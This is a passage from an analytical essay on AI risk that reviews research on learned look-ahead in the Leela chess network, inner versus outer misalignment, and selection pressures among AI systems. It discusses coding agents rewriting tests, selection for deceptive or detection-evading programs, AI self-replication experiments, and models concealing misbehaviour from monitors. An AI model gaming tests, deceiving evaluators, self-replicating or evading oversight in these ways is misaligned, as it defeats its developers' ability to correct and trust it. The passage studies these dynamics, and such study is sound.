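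This is strong evidence that the network takes account of where a line of play leads. It doesn't establish that Leela is a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense, because Jenner and colleagues examined one line at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025) studied the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which later researchers credit with finding more attention heads involved in look-ahead.

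### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether this look-ahead determines which move the network plays. They applied the network's final move-choosing step to every intermediate layer, which shows the move it would play if it stopped there. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles where this step gave the correct move at a middle layer but a wrong one at the last layer, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In nearly half of the 8,648 puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

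The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, even though it played the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues, a separate team, repeated the earlier tests on them and again found that the landing square of the later move had an outsized effect. A formula could identify that move from the network's internal state with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

A preference for safe play seems to override the solution. About 87% of the dropped solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. To test this, the researchers shifted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72% of the dropped puzzles. But on a broader set of puzzles, the same change also let it solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are usually right in puzzles, so some of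 the improvement may come from a general shift toward bold moves rather than from removing a particular override. Sandmann and colleagues also say that they don't know how the network implements the preference, and that they tested its causes in only one network.

For premise 3, the two chess papers suggest that gradient descent can produce look-ahead, and that the resulting network combines it with habits that sometimes override it. Other networks may rely more on one or the other. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that found planning in networks playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, so training doesn't always produce an exact procedure even when one exists.

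Evidence from games transfers to language models only loosely, as Jenner and colleagues caution. They mention that Pal and colleagues (2023) could partly predict a language model's upcoming words from its internal values at earlier words. This is a correlation, and to count as planning, the information about later words would have to affect the model's choice of the present word. Patching tests for this kind of effect in the chess network.

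### How a goal can match in training and differ later

Premise 4 needs only a coincidence that lasts through training, like the one between doors and red things in the mazes. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser "robustly aligned" if its goal continues to match the training criterion when circumstances change, and "pseudo-aligned" if the two match only on the training data. Once training stops, the criterion no longer influences what the program does. In a maze with blue doors, a pseudo-aligned program could still find its way to every red object. This is worse than ordinary incompetence because the program would use the skill it learned in training to pursue the wrong goal effectively.

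The dropped chess puzzles provide a measured example of something similar. Leela's trainers taught the network to reproduce how often a search tried each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the dropped puzzles to find out what the training would have rewarded there. On average, 93% of the search's tries went to the right move. The training would therefore have rewarded the sacrifice, but the network had learned a preference for safety. That preference presumably agreed with the training criterion in ordinary games, but it disagrees with it in these rare positions, which most likely never came up in training.

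However, a preference for safe moves barely counts as a goal, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the network plans ways to stay safe. Here the part that looks ahead agreed with the criterion and a habit departed from it, whereas the worry about mesa-optimisers is that the looking ahead will itself serve the wrong end. The network's estimate of who will win also favoured the right move over the move it played in 97% of the dropped puzzles. It is hard to say whether the network's objective is reflected in that estimate or in its choice of move. This supports the doubt, raised earlier about people as well as programs, that a trained system must have one identifiable objective.

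Sandmann and colleagues point to related findings in language models. A correct answer can be readable in the middle layers but overridden in the late ones, either by false examples in the prompt or by sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy is a natural candidate for premise 4, because if people rate a model's answers, being right and being agreeable will usually earn the same rating, except when the user is mistaken.

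Training can go wrong here in two ways, which need different remedies. Suppose developers train a coding agent on 1,000 tasks and reward it whenever its program passes the tests. If the agent can't edit the test files in any task, an agent that aims to write working code and one that aims to pass the tests earn the same rewards. The difference appears only when somebody deploys the agent where it can edit the test files, and it rewrites a test that it can't pass. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the agent's goal differs from the training criterion. Now suppose that the agent could edit the test files in 20 of the 1,000 tasks and that nobody checked them. Rewriting a test then earned full marks, so the criterion differed from what the developers wanted. This is a failure of outer alignment, and the behaviour is usually called reward hacking.

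A user who finds a rewritten test can't tell which of the two happened. More training on the same tasks would make no difference in the first case, but it would strengthen the habit in the second, because rewriting tests would still be rewarded. Adding tasks with files the agent can edit and penalising every rewrite would help in both cases, if the developers think to do it and their checks catch the rewrites. An agent that learned to avoid only the rewrites the checks can detect would also score perfectly.

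Pope is more optimistic. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and expects none of the techniques to clash badly with any of the advances. Most of the advances, such as a better balance between model size and data, make training more efficient or adjust the network's design. None of those would obviously change what a model aims at. His list is therefore weak evidence about training that rewards a model for completing long tasks, because that training selects among aims.

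### Planning that nobody requested and planning that developers train for

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce an optimiser that nobody intended, and that an optimiser, intended or not, might have the wrong goal. The evidence so far bears more on one worry than the other, because the systems differ in how much of their planning the developers intended.

At one extreme, engineers build planning into the network. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, whose structure includes a tree search over possible futures, so training only fills in the details. The chess network is an intermediate case. Its designers did not build look-ahead into its layers, but as Jenner and colleagues note in an appendix, it was trained on records of a hand-written search guided by an earlier network. Imitating a planner's decisions in a single pass strongly favours learning some planning.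 The result is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can find look-ahead, but weak evidence that look-ahead arises when the training task doesn't favour it.

The work on Sokoban comes closer to that. Bush and colleagues describe the planning they found as emergent, and they studied model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards without being given a model of the game to plan with. But nobody plays Sokoban well without thinking ahead. A planner would be much more surprising in a network trained for something like sorting photographs, and none of this research has found one there.

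Language-model developers now mostly train models to be agents directly, because customers want work done. They reward chains of thought that end in a correct answer, or they give a model tools and a task of many steps and reward it for finishing. Sandmann and colleagues compare the first kind of training to Leela's. The model guides a search through possible chains of thought and is then trained on the successful ones. In the toy model, the gain from search depended on the variety of situations, and developers deliberately supply that variety in training.

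Training agents deliberately changes which premises are in dispute. When a developer pays for agents and keeps adjusting the training until they work, it matters less whether an undirected process would have produced one. Getting to an agent through small improvements becomes an engineering problem, and people can step in wherever progress stalls, for instance by adding easier tasks or worked examples. In 2019, people worried that an optimiser would appear unexpectedly in a system meant to be something simpler, and that is now a smaller part of the concern. Which goal the agent ends up with is still as much of a concern, because developers who intend to create an agent still specify a reward and get whatever goal earned it.

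Intended agency does have an advantage for supervision, because developers know that the system plans and can test how it plans and what for. A reasoning model also writes down at least some of its steps in ordinary language. Finding a two-move plan in Leela, by contrast, took activation patching on thousands of puzzles. But the chess results also give a reason not to rely too heavily on visible output. In thousands of positions, the network didn't play the winning move even though its middle layers had already found it.

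## Selection among competing AI systems

Selection continues after training ends. A developer trains several versions of a model and releases the best one, customers keep using the products that suit them, and engineers base the next version on the systems that did well. A system that fails at any of these stages leaves no successors. The candidates are now whole systems, each with its trained network, instructions and tools, and their fitness depends largely on how many people want to run them.

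In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this process meets the biological definition of natural selection and will tend to have the same result as in biology. The definition, from the biologist Richard Lewontin, requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring inherit them. AI development seems to meet these conditions, since companies offer many different systems, some do better than others, and developers carry the features of successful ones into new ones. Boudry and Friederich set out Hendrycks's argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it.

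Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Animals help each other mainly when the beneficiary is a relative or is likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to hold for AI systems far more capable than people, so he expects competition to favour systems that preserve themselves and gather resources. A firm might use two bookkeeping agents, one that keeps records in a standard format and another that uses a format only it can read. The firm could replace the first in an afternoon but might keep the second for years, even though nobody designed it to be hard to replace. Because AI generations are short, such traits could accumulate much faster than in animals.

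### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations on several scales, such as how accurate copying is and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. AI systems are far from the typical Darwinian case on some of these scales. New models can differ greatly from old ones, and developers borrow each other's ideas, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

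The closest biological comparison, in their view, is domestication. Dogs vary, reproduce at different rates and resemble their parents, but the breeder decides which ones mate. Breeders can select for docility, and so can AI companies whose customers want obedient products. Fierce competition doesn't change this, because docility can be a condition of winning, as it is in dog shows.

The scales measure how closely AI development resembles evolution in the wild, not how dangerous it is. Boudry and Friederich count borrowing between lineages as a departure from Darwinian evolution. But bacteria also copy resistance genes from quite different bacteria, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Foresight is reassuring only while the designers are people who want docile systems, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that self-improving AI could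 make the large designed changes they have in mind. They also leave aside Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, which doesn't depend on natural selection.

They do agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous if highly capable systems "go feral", that is, reproduce without human supervision.

### The exchange over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, is a warning by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes, as in Tierra, where parasites evolved that nobody had planned. The three think current research is pushing AI towards the ecosystem scenario.

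Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction, but Müller and colleagues find domestication much less reassuring. People bred cattle for milk and dogs for their coats, and neither trait affects whether the owner can control the animal's breeding. AI developers select for intelligence, and superior intelligence lets people control animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for traits that get around it. If a sweep deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a rare variant, the ratio of variant to ordinary copies rises 50-fold.

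Boudry replied at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a condensed version in July as a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral". He points out that engineers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability without making them any harder to control. In his view, a drive to dominate has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

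The chess example is weaker than it seems, because playing better chess has no bearing on who controls the engine. But a coding agent gets better at finding faults in software, and its operators rely on software to contain it. Boudry may be right that ability doesn't create a motive to escape, but if another part of training did, a more capable coding agent would be harder to contain.

Müller and colleagues also objected that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different users may select for engagement, for attacks on other systems or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders' varied goals make it less likely that all lineages develop the same bad trait. If criminals breed an AI for crime, he says, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.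 That is a fair point about blame, but it matters less for premise 5, because a program bred to evade detection is as hard to find as one that evolved to do so.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks current language models deceive mostly by imitation, because they continue stories as human authors would. A Darwinian explanation would need deceptive systems to out-reproduce honest ones over many generations, whereas AI companies retrain a model that is caught deceiving. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or training. They add that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by outward behaviour, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting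 weaknesses in the host machines. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but think the ability could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, as animal breeders did for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is reassuring only if the animals couldn't behave differently when the breeder was watching. In the Z80 soup, even 32-byte programs evolved to act differently during tests.

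Neither side disputes premise 1, and both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They differ on premise 5, particularly on whether people who control copying today can keep that control while selecting for ever more capable systems. Müller and colleagues think such selection undermines the breeder's control. Boudry thinks people would lose control only if something else went wrong first, such as an accidental release. Even then, he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent victory for the programs. But as he and Friederich note, most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, so their record is weak evidence about programs that evolve.

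### A system that evolves its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test of these claims because both sides discuss it. It picks an agent from an archive of coding agents, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version does anything useful or interesting. Successful versions can be modified in turn. Since the agents' task is to write code, an improvement can also make them better at producing further improvements.

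Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, SWE-bench (software bugs to fix) and Polyglot (programming exercises).

A second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), lists five properties that regulators should check to see whether a deployed system contains an evolutionary loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine, as Boudry describes it, compares with that list as follows.

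| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | Only within a process that researchers set up and run |
| Passes changes on to later versions | Yes, as modified code |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, a language model rewrites the code |
| Is under selection | Yes, by tests that researchers chose |
| Can act on the outside world | No agent reproduces outside the experiment |

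So one working system today has variation, inheritance and selection, and its variation is far better directed than random mutation. But the agents don't control their own copying. Researchers decide what counts as success and supply the machines, and if they stop running a lineage, its agents have no other way to reproduce.

Other systems have different combinations of these properties. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. AIDE², a research agent, repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results. Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and tools as well as models, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules address the row of the table where the Darwin Gödel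 Machine differs most from an ecosystem.

### The Price equation

Boudry relies on retraining to remove bad traits, while Hendrycks relies on competition to spread them. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, puts both effects into one sum. Let *z* be the amount of some trait in each variant and *f* the variant's fitness, here the number of copies it leaves. From one generation to the next,

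change in average z = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + Σ s(z′ − z).

The first term is the effect of selection. In it, f̄ is average fitness and Cov(f, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the effect of changes between parent and offspring. In it, *s* is each variant's share after selection and *z*′ is the average amount of the trait in that variant's offspring.

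Suppose a company sells two variants of a coding agent in equal numbers. When a program fails its tests, both variants sometimes rewrite the tests. Variant B does this more often, so it seems to finish more work, and customers start more copies of it. Before releasing the new copies, the company retrains them, which reduces each variant's rate of rewriting tests by a quarter.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
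|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Copies left by each agent | 2 | 3 |
| Share after copying | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks with rewritten tests, before retraining | 10% | 30% |
| Tasks with rewritten tests, after retraining | 7.5% | 22.5% |

The average rate starts at 20%. The covariance is ½(−0.5)(−10) + ½(0.5)(10) = 5. Dividing this by the average fitness of 2.5 shows that selection raises the average rate by 2 percentage points. Retraining changes it by 0.4 × (−2.5) + 0.6 × (−7.5) = −5.5 points, so the average falls to 16.5%.

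In this example, breeding lowers the average more than selection raises it, but it has to be repeated in every generation because selection continues. To hold the average at 20%, retraining must cut the rates by about 9% each time. If retraining taught both variants only to avoid detection, the company might measure a fall to 16.5% while the true rate rose to 22%.

Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. In the example they do depend on it, through the customers, even if the agents don't know or care. Whether real markets work this way depends on how often customers notice the deception.

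The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance is then the variance of fitness, which is never negative. So if offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average fitness would rise from 2.5 to 2.6. But if changes between generations made each variant's offspring 5% less fit than their parents, it would fall to 2.47 despite the selection.

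### Programs that design their successors

Those changes between generations would be very large if AI systems designed their own successors. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the standard biological model, in which mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Even in this model, the fittest type doesn't always win. A very fit type can lose to a less fit one if most mutations ruin its offspring, while the less fit type's mutants are nearly as good as their parents. In Harris's formula with two dimensions of variation, a peak of fitness 3 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports growth by a factor of 1.15 per generation, while a peak of fitness 2 that is ten times as wide supports growth by a factor of 1.81. Harris says experiments on viruses have confirmed the effect.

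For AI, he replaces the landscape with a tree that branches without end. Each program designs successors with probabilities that follow from its code and that people can't set. People control fitness by deciding how much computing to give each program's descendants. No lineage returns to an earlier program, so there is no reason to expect the population to settle down.

Without further assumptions, fitness doesn't have to rise. The simplest counterexample is a tree with a single branch, where each program designs only one kind of successor and each successor is less fit than the last. Selection can't prevent this decline because there are no alternatives to select. A capable program might design a worse one because, as Harris notes, a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards later success.

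A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over a very long time, of the average fitness of its descendants in each generation. Suppose program A has fitness 4 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation A has four descendants and B has one, so an evaluator who looked only at the first generation would wrongly choose A. After three generations they have four each, and after ten A still has four while B has 512. The lineage exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B.

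Harris then adds the conditions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a minimum chance, η, of starting a line of descendants just like itself, which he calls η-locking. Together, these conditions guarantee that the population concentrates on the highest fitness that any reachable program has. Locking helps because a good design can no longer disappear through its own successors' mistakes. If 1% of a population is locked at fitness 3 and the rest stays at 2, the locked line is in the majority after 12 generations.

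Locking requires descendants to keep their parent's fitness as well as its design. Preserving the design is easy, because software copies easily and an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's keeps earlier agents available. But in a fast market, an exact copy of last year's best model will usually attract fewer users than the original did, so locking may fail where competition is strongest.

People may not be better off even when fitness reaches its maximum. Harris considers cases where a program's usefulness to people is correlated with its fitness but not fully determined by it. If there is a limit to how harmful a program can be, average usefulness settles at the value predicted from maximum fitness. Without that limit, the outcome can be catastrophic, because a few programs could do enough damage to outweigh the benefits of all the others.

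In Harris's model of deception, suppose human evaluators allocate computing by a score that adds a program's genuine capability, up to 10, to the evaluators' false impressions of it, also up to 10. An honest program can't score above 10. Only a fully capable and fully deceptive program reaches the maximum of 20, so under his conditions the population ends up consisting of such programs. Capability doesn't protect against deception, because a program doesn't have to choose between them. Boudry wanted to see deception that is heritable and increases fitness. The model assumes both, and it leaves open whether retraining reduces the fitness of deceptive programs enough to reverse the result.

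Harris suggests basing reproduction on well-defined computing tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for charming an evaluator, but a program can also cheat on an automatic test, as the sorting program that returned an empty list did. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and it doesn't let a program change how it designs successors after observing what people reward, which a capable designer would presumably do.

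### How fast self-directed evolution could be

Harris's theorem about maximum fitness gives no timescale. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. Each individual in its model makes one choice, taking action *a* with an inherited probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In each generation, there is a probability *p* that *a* is the right choice for everyone; otherwise *b* is. Individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring.

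A lineage that always makes the same choice dies out the first time it is wrong. Long-run growth is highest when *f* equals *p*, and the growth lost at any other value is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If *p* is 0.8, a lineage with *f* = 0.5 loses 0.19, so it typically grows about 18% less per generation than the best lineage.

Under *Darwinian* evolution, no lineage changes its *f*, so the population adapts only as the best lineage outgrows the others. If all the others have *f* = 0.5, the best lineage needs about 72 generations to reach half the population when it starts as one in a million, and about 143 when it starts as one in a trillion. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, individuals pass on what they learn during their lives, so the population can adapt without a rare lineage having to take over. *Agent-directed* evolution adds a search, in which each individual decides how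 many variants of itself to generate and keeps the best for further learning.

Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian the slowest, if learning is effective enough. Trying more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. On the easiest problems, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

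The ranking is more believable than any particular speed. The model has only one choice between two options, and the right probability stays fixed while the population adapts. Designing a better AI system involves a huge number of choices, and each new system may change what works for the next. The model also measures speed in generations, and a generation that tests a hundred variants uses more computation than one that tests none.

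The basic model assumes that individuals can tell which variant is best, but Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. If it rewards variants for approaching *f* = 0.5 when the true optimum is 0.8, more search brings the population to 0.5 sooner and measured performance keeps improving, but the loss of 0.19 remains. Selection by real results can eventually correct the error, perhaps slowly. In the breeder scenario, the people who set the target would have to notice the problem first.

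### When selection could favour helping people

Hendrycks doubted that returned favours would keep advanced AI cooperative. Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when such favours could do so in a companion paper from the same month, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their sense, an aligned copy of an AI system spends some of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on its own replication. If everyone shares the benefits of the service, including the self-directed systems, then aligned systems give up resources that their competitors keep for replication, and selection removes them.

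Shared failures can change this. Copies in the same lineage run on the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop all of them at once, and people may prefer to restart the copies that have served them. In a simplified example with invented numbers, everything fails in one generation out of five, at random, and people restart only the aligned copies. In the other generations, self-directed copies double while aligned copies grow by half. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is 80% aligned, but it grows only slightly faster than a fully aligned one (39% per generation against 38%).

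Now suppose people can't tell aligned copies from self-directed ones very well, and restart half of the self-directed ones too. Alignment then loses its advantage, and selection favours lineages with none. The same happens if people choose perfectly but half of the self-directed copies can restart themselves. Lo and Zhao find both thresholds in their full model, where selection favours no alignment if people identify aligned copies too poorly or if AI systems recover too well without people's help.

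Both conditions could fail over time. AI lineages might put resources into their own recovery, or become so numerous that people can restart only a small fraction of them. Checking which copies are aligned takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit when others do. Lo and Zhao also describe cases where selection keeps AI partly helpful but the human population still declines. If AI can't recover without people, this decline weakens AI too, which under Lo and Zhao's assumptions keeps it from eliminating humanity.

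These results rest on strong assumptions. Behaviour is assumed to be heritable and of only two kinds, and the model of human population growth assumes that aligned activity helps and self-directed activity harms. The systems also don't reason about people. A system that did might serve people well only until it could restart itself, and its record up to that point would look like that of an aligned system.

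Penalties can make alignment more attractive, but Lo and Zhao find that penalties work only within a range of strengths. Systems still benefit from self-directed behaviour if penalties are too weak, and they benefit more from hiding or evading control than from complying if penalties are too strong and evaluation is imperfect. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Alignment produced by penalties tends to erode once the penalties end, unless people continue to favour the systems that help them.

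## How far computing costs hold such agents back

Competition can favour an agent-like program only if somebody can find it and afford to run it. Whoever runs the selection process pays to find the program only once, because copying it costs almost nothing, but its users pay for every copy they run and every decision it makes. The sceptic's doubts about premise 3 cover both costs, but the two should be considered separately because the cost of finding such a program has changed far more in recent years than the cost of running one.

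### What blind search costs

A search is blind if a failed trial gives no hint about what to try next. If a fraction *p* of candidates would succeed, a blind search takes 1/*p* trials on average. In the soup experiments, each program is 512 bits long, but about one random program in 29 million is a replicator, which is as likely as guessing about 25 bits correctly. The odds are this good because many different replicators work and, as Knierim and colleagues note, not all of a replicator's bytes affect how it functions. The number of trials depends on how much of the program has to be exactly right, so a long program can be easy to find.

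Suppose a simple planner works only if 100 bits are exactly right. Blind search would take 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰. At a million operations per trial, blind search would take 10³⁶ operations and the replicator about 3 × 10¹³, which an ordinary processor could do in a few hours.

Faster computers hardly help, since ten times as much computing extends the search by only 3.3 bits. At a million operations per trial, 10²⁶ operations cover about 66 bits, and 10⁴¹ operations, a million billion times as many, cover about 116.

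Rewarding partial success greatly reduces the computing a search needs, as it did for the sorting program with four parts. The table shows the same 100 bits divided into equal steps, assuming that the search detects and keeps each completed step.

| Rewarded steps | Bits in each step | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 25 | 130 million |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 |

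In practice, the steps won't be equal. If two of the ten steps bring no reward until both are complete, the total rises from about 10,000 trials to about a million, nearly all of them needed for that pair. If five steps bring no reward until all five are complete, the total rises to about 10¹⁵. The longest unrewarded stretch therefore determines almost the whole number of trials, so nobody can tell from the amount of available computing alone whether selection could produce a planner.

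Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about training. The score doesn't have to rise at every step on the way to a planner, because training can cross some dips, and they think a lot depends on how large a dip it can cross. There is some reason to expect the dips to be small, since memory and forecasts can earn a reward in tasks that involve no planning. A program that has both would still need to start comparing forecasts and acting on the better one, which might be a short step or a long one.

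### How much computing evolution used

Natural selection produced planners, so the total computation it used might indicate how much such a search needs. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each creature were one blind trial, that many trials could cover only the possibilities encoded by 100 to 133 bits. Baum concluded that evolution can't have worked by brute force, so it must have proceeded through many rewarded steps.

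Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing needed to repeat the process. They count 10¹⁹ insects with about 100,000 neurons each, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. Simulating a neuron for one second could take anything from about one operation to about ten billion, depending on the detail. To fit a billion years of this into a one-year run, they say, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Over the whole year that is roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. (The inputs they list actually give a lower end about a thousand times higher.)

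Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, known as "Bio Anchors", estimated that animals have performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total since the first neurons evolved. Cotra took that period to be 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that most animals were about as simple as a nematode worm, and that all the animals alive at any moment together performed 10²⁵ operations a second.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, uses a different method and estimates how much computation could have been powered by all the energy Earth has received from the Sun. That energy could have powered 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the human brain's efficiency, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of the whole human body. Ahuja and Schmidt treat both figures as upper limits because they assume that the average user of that energy computed less efficiently than a person. Using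 the lowest energy per operation that physics allows would raise the limit by four to six orders of magnitude.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and reports that the computing available for training has grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. This figure is an extrapolation, because developers rarely publish the actual number, and it could easily be several times too high or too low. It is about 5 × 10¹⁴ times smaller than Cotra's estimate, a gap that would take another 26 years to close at the same rate.

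The comparison with evolution is much less precise than it looks. Much of natural selection went into things an engineer could ignore, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" in computing, and a saving of 15 would be enough to close the gap.

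Other corrections would raise the estimate. Animals evolved in a world that already existed, but a computer would have to simulate one, and Nuño Sempere criticised Cotra's estimate for leaving out that computation. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to calculate how much it would take but made little progress. If the environment received as much computing as Cotra gives the neurons, each square metre of Earth's surface would get about 20 billion operations a second. That may be plenty for a rough simulation, but it is far too little for an exact one.

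Earth's history may understate the computation needed to evolve human-level intelligence, because everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, however rarely that happens. If it evolves on only one in a million planets with life, the average computation per success is a million times Earth's, or 10⁴⁷ operations on Cotra's figures. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more extreme case, one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and find that whether we can dismiss it depends partly on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. They do think the evolutionary record rules out many specific accounts in which intelligence is exceedingly hard to evolve.

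### A limit set by the selective environment

A search can't extract more information from its environment than the environment contains. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, treats natural selection as a filter, like the demon that James Clerk Maxwell imagined sorting fast molecules from slow ones. When selection reduces *N* equally common variants to one, the population gains log *N* of information about what the filter lets through and loses all the other variants.

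Krakauer concludes that organisms cannot exceed the complexity of their selective environment. Learning lets an animal discard a wrong guess without dying, but what it learns can't be more complex than the reward signals it learns from.

A selection process that scores programs only on sorting won't preserve code for dealing with account owners, because that code doesn't affect the score. Such code might appear by accident, but mutation would erode it. This limit is a good reason not to worry about narrow searches.

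Krakauer's bound is much less reassuring about rich environments, or even about simple ones that generate their own difficulty. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaZero became superhuman at the game by playing against itself. This needn't break the bound if complexity is measured by length of description, since the rules and a short training procedure together specify the result. But a result with a short description can take a huge amount of computation to produce, and so can be highly skilled. Krakauer allows for something similar in nature, where organisms create new selection pressures by changing their surroundings. Language models start from a far richer environment than Go, namely an enormous quantity of text written by people who plan.

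### Starting from a model that already plans

The main reply to the sceptic is that selection no longer starts from random programs or primitive nervous systems, although almost everything above assumes it does. Developers have trained models that can plan, and some publish the parameters (a network's numerical settings) for anyone to download. A later selection process can start with one of these models and vary its instructions, tools or parameters. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a language model rewrites the code of a coding agent.

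The number of bits needed then depends on how common the wanted behaviour is among variants of that model. If one variant in a thousand has it, ten bits are enough, even if finding the same behaviour among random programs would take thousands of bits.

Planning also helps a program get through steps that bring no reward on their own. Suppose an unwanted program has to obtain an account, transfer its files and start a copy, and gains nothing until all three are done. Blind variation with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each stage would take about a billion trials. A program that can work out the sequence in advance could succeed in very few, because it doesn't need a reward at each stage. It still has to carry out every stage well enough, and an operator may have blocked one of them.

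New planners are also getting cheaper to train. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's forecast with estimates by the research group Epoch, and finds that the efficiency of training methods improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed 30%. If efficiency kept tripling each year, after five years a given ability would take 1/243 of the computing, and a $100 million training run would cost about $400,000 even if chips got no cheaper. The rate may not last, and it varies by a factor of about ten between easy and hard tasks. Still, training costs have been falling quickly, so they may not keep planners rare.

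### Why charging for time favours stored rules

The sceptic has a better case on the computation needed to run such agents. A program that manages a warehouse might meet 10,000 kinds of order, each of which takes a million operations to work out. Training could work out every response beforehand in 10¹⁰ operations, and the program could then look up each answer in perhaps 100. Over a million orders, the stored rules would take little more than the original 10¹⁰ operations, while working out every order from scratch would take 10¹², about a hundred times as many.

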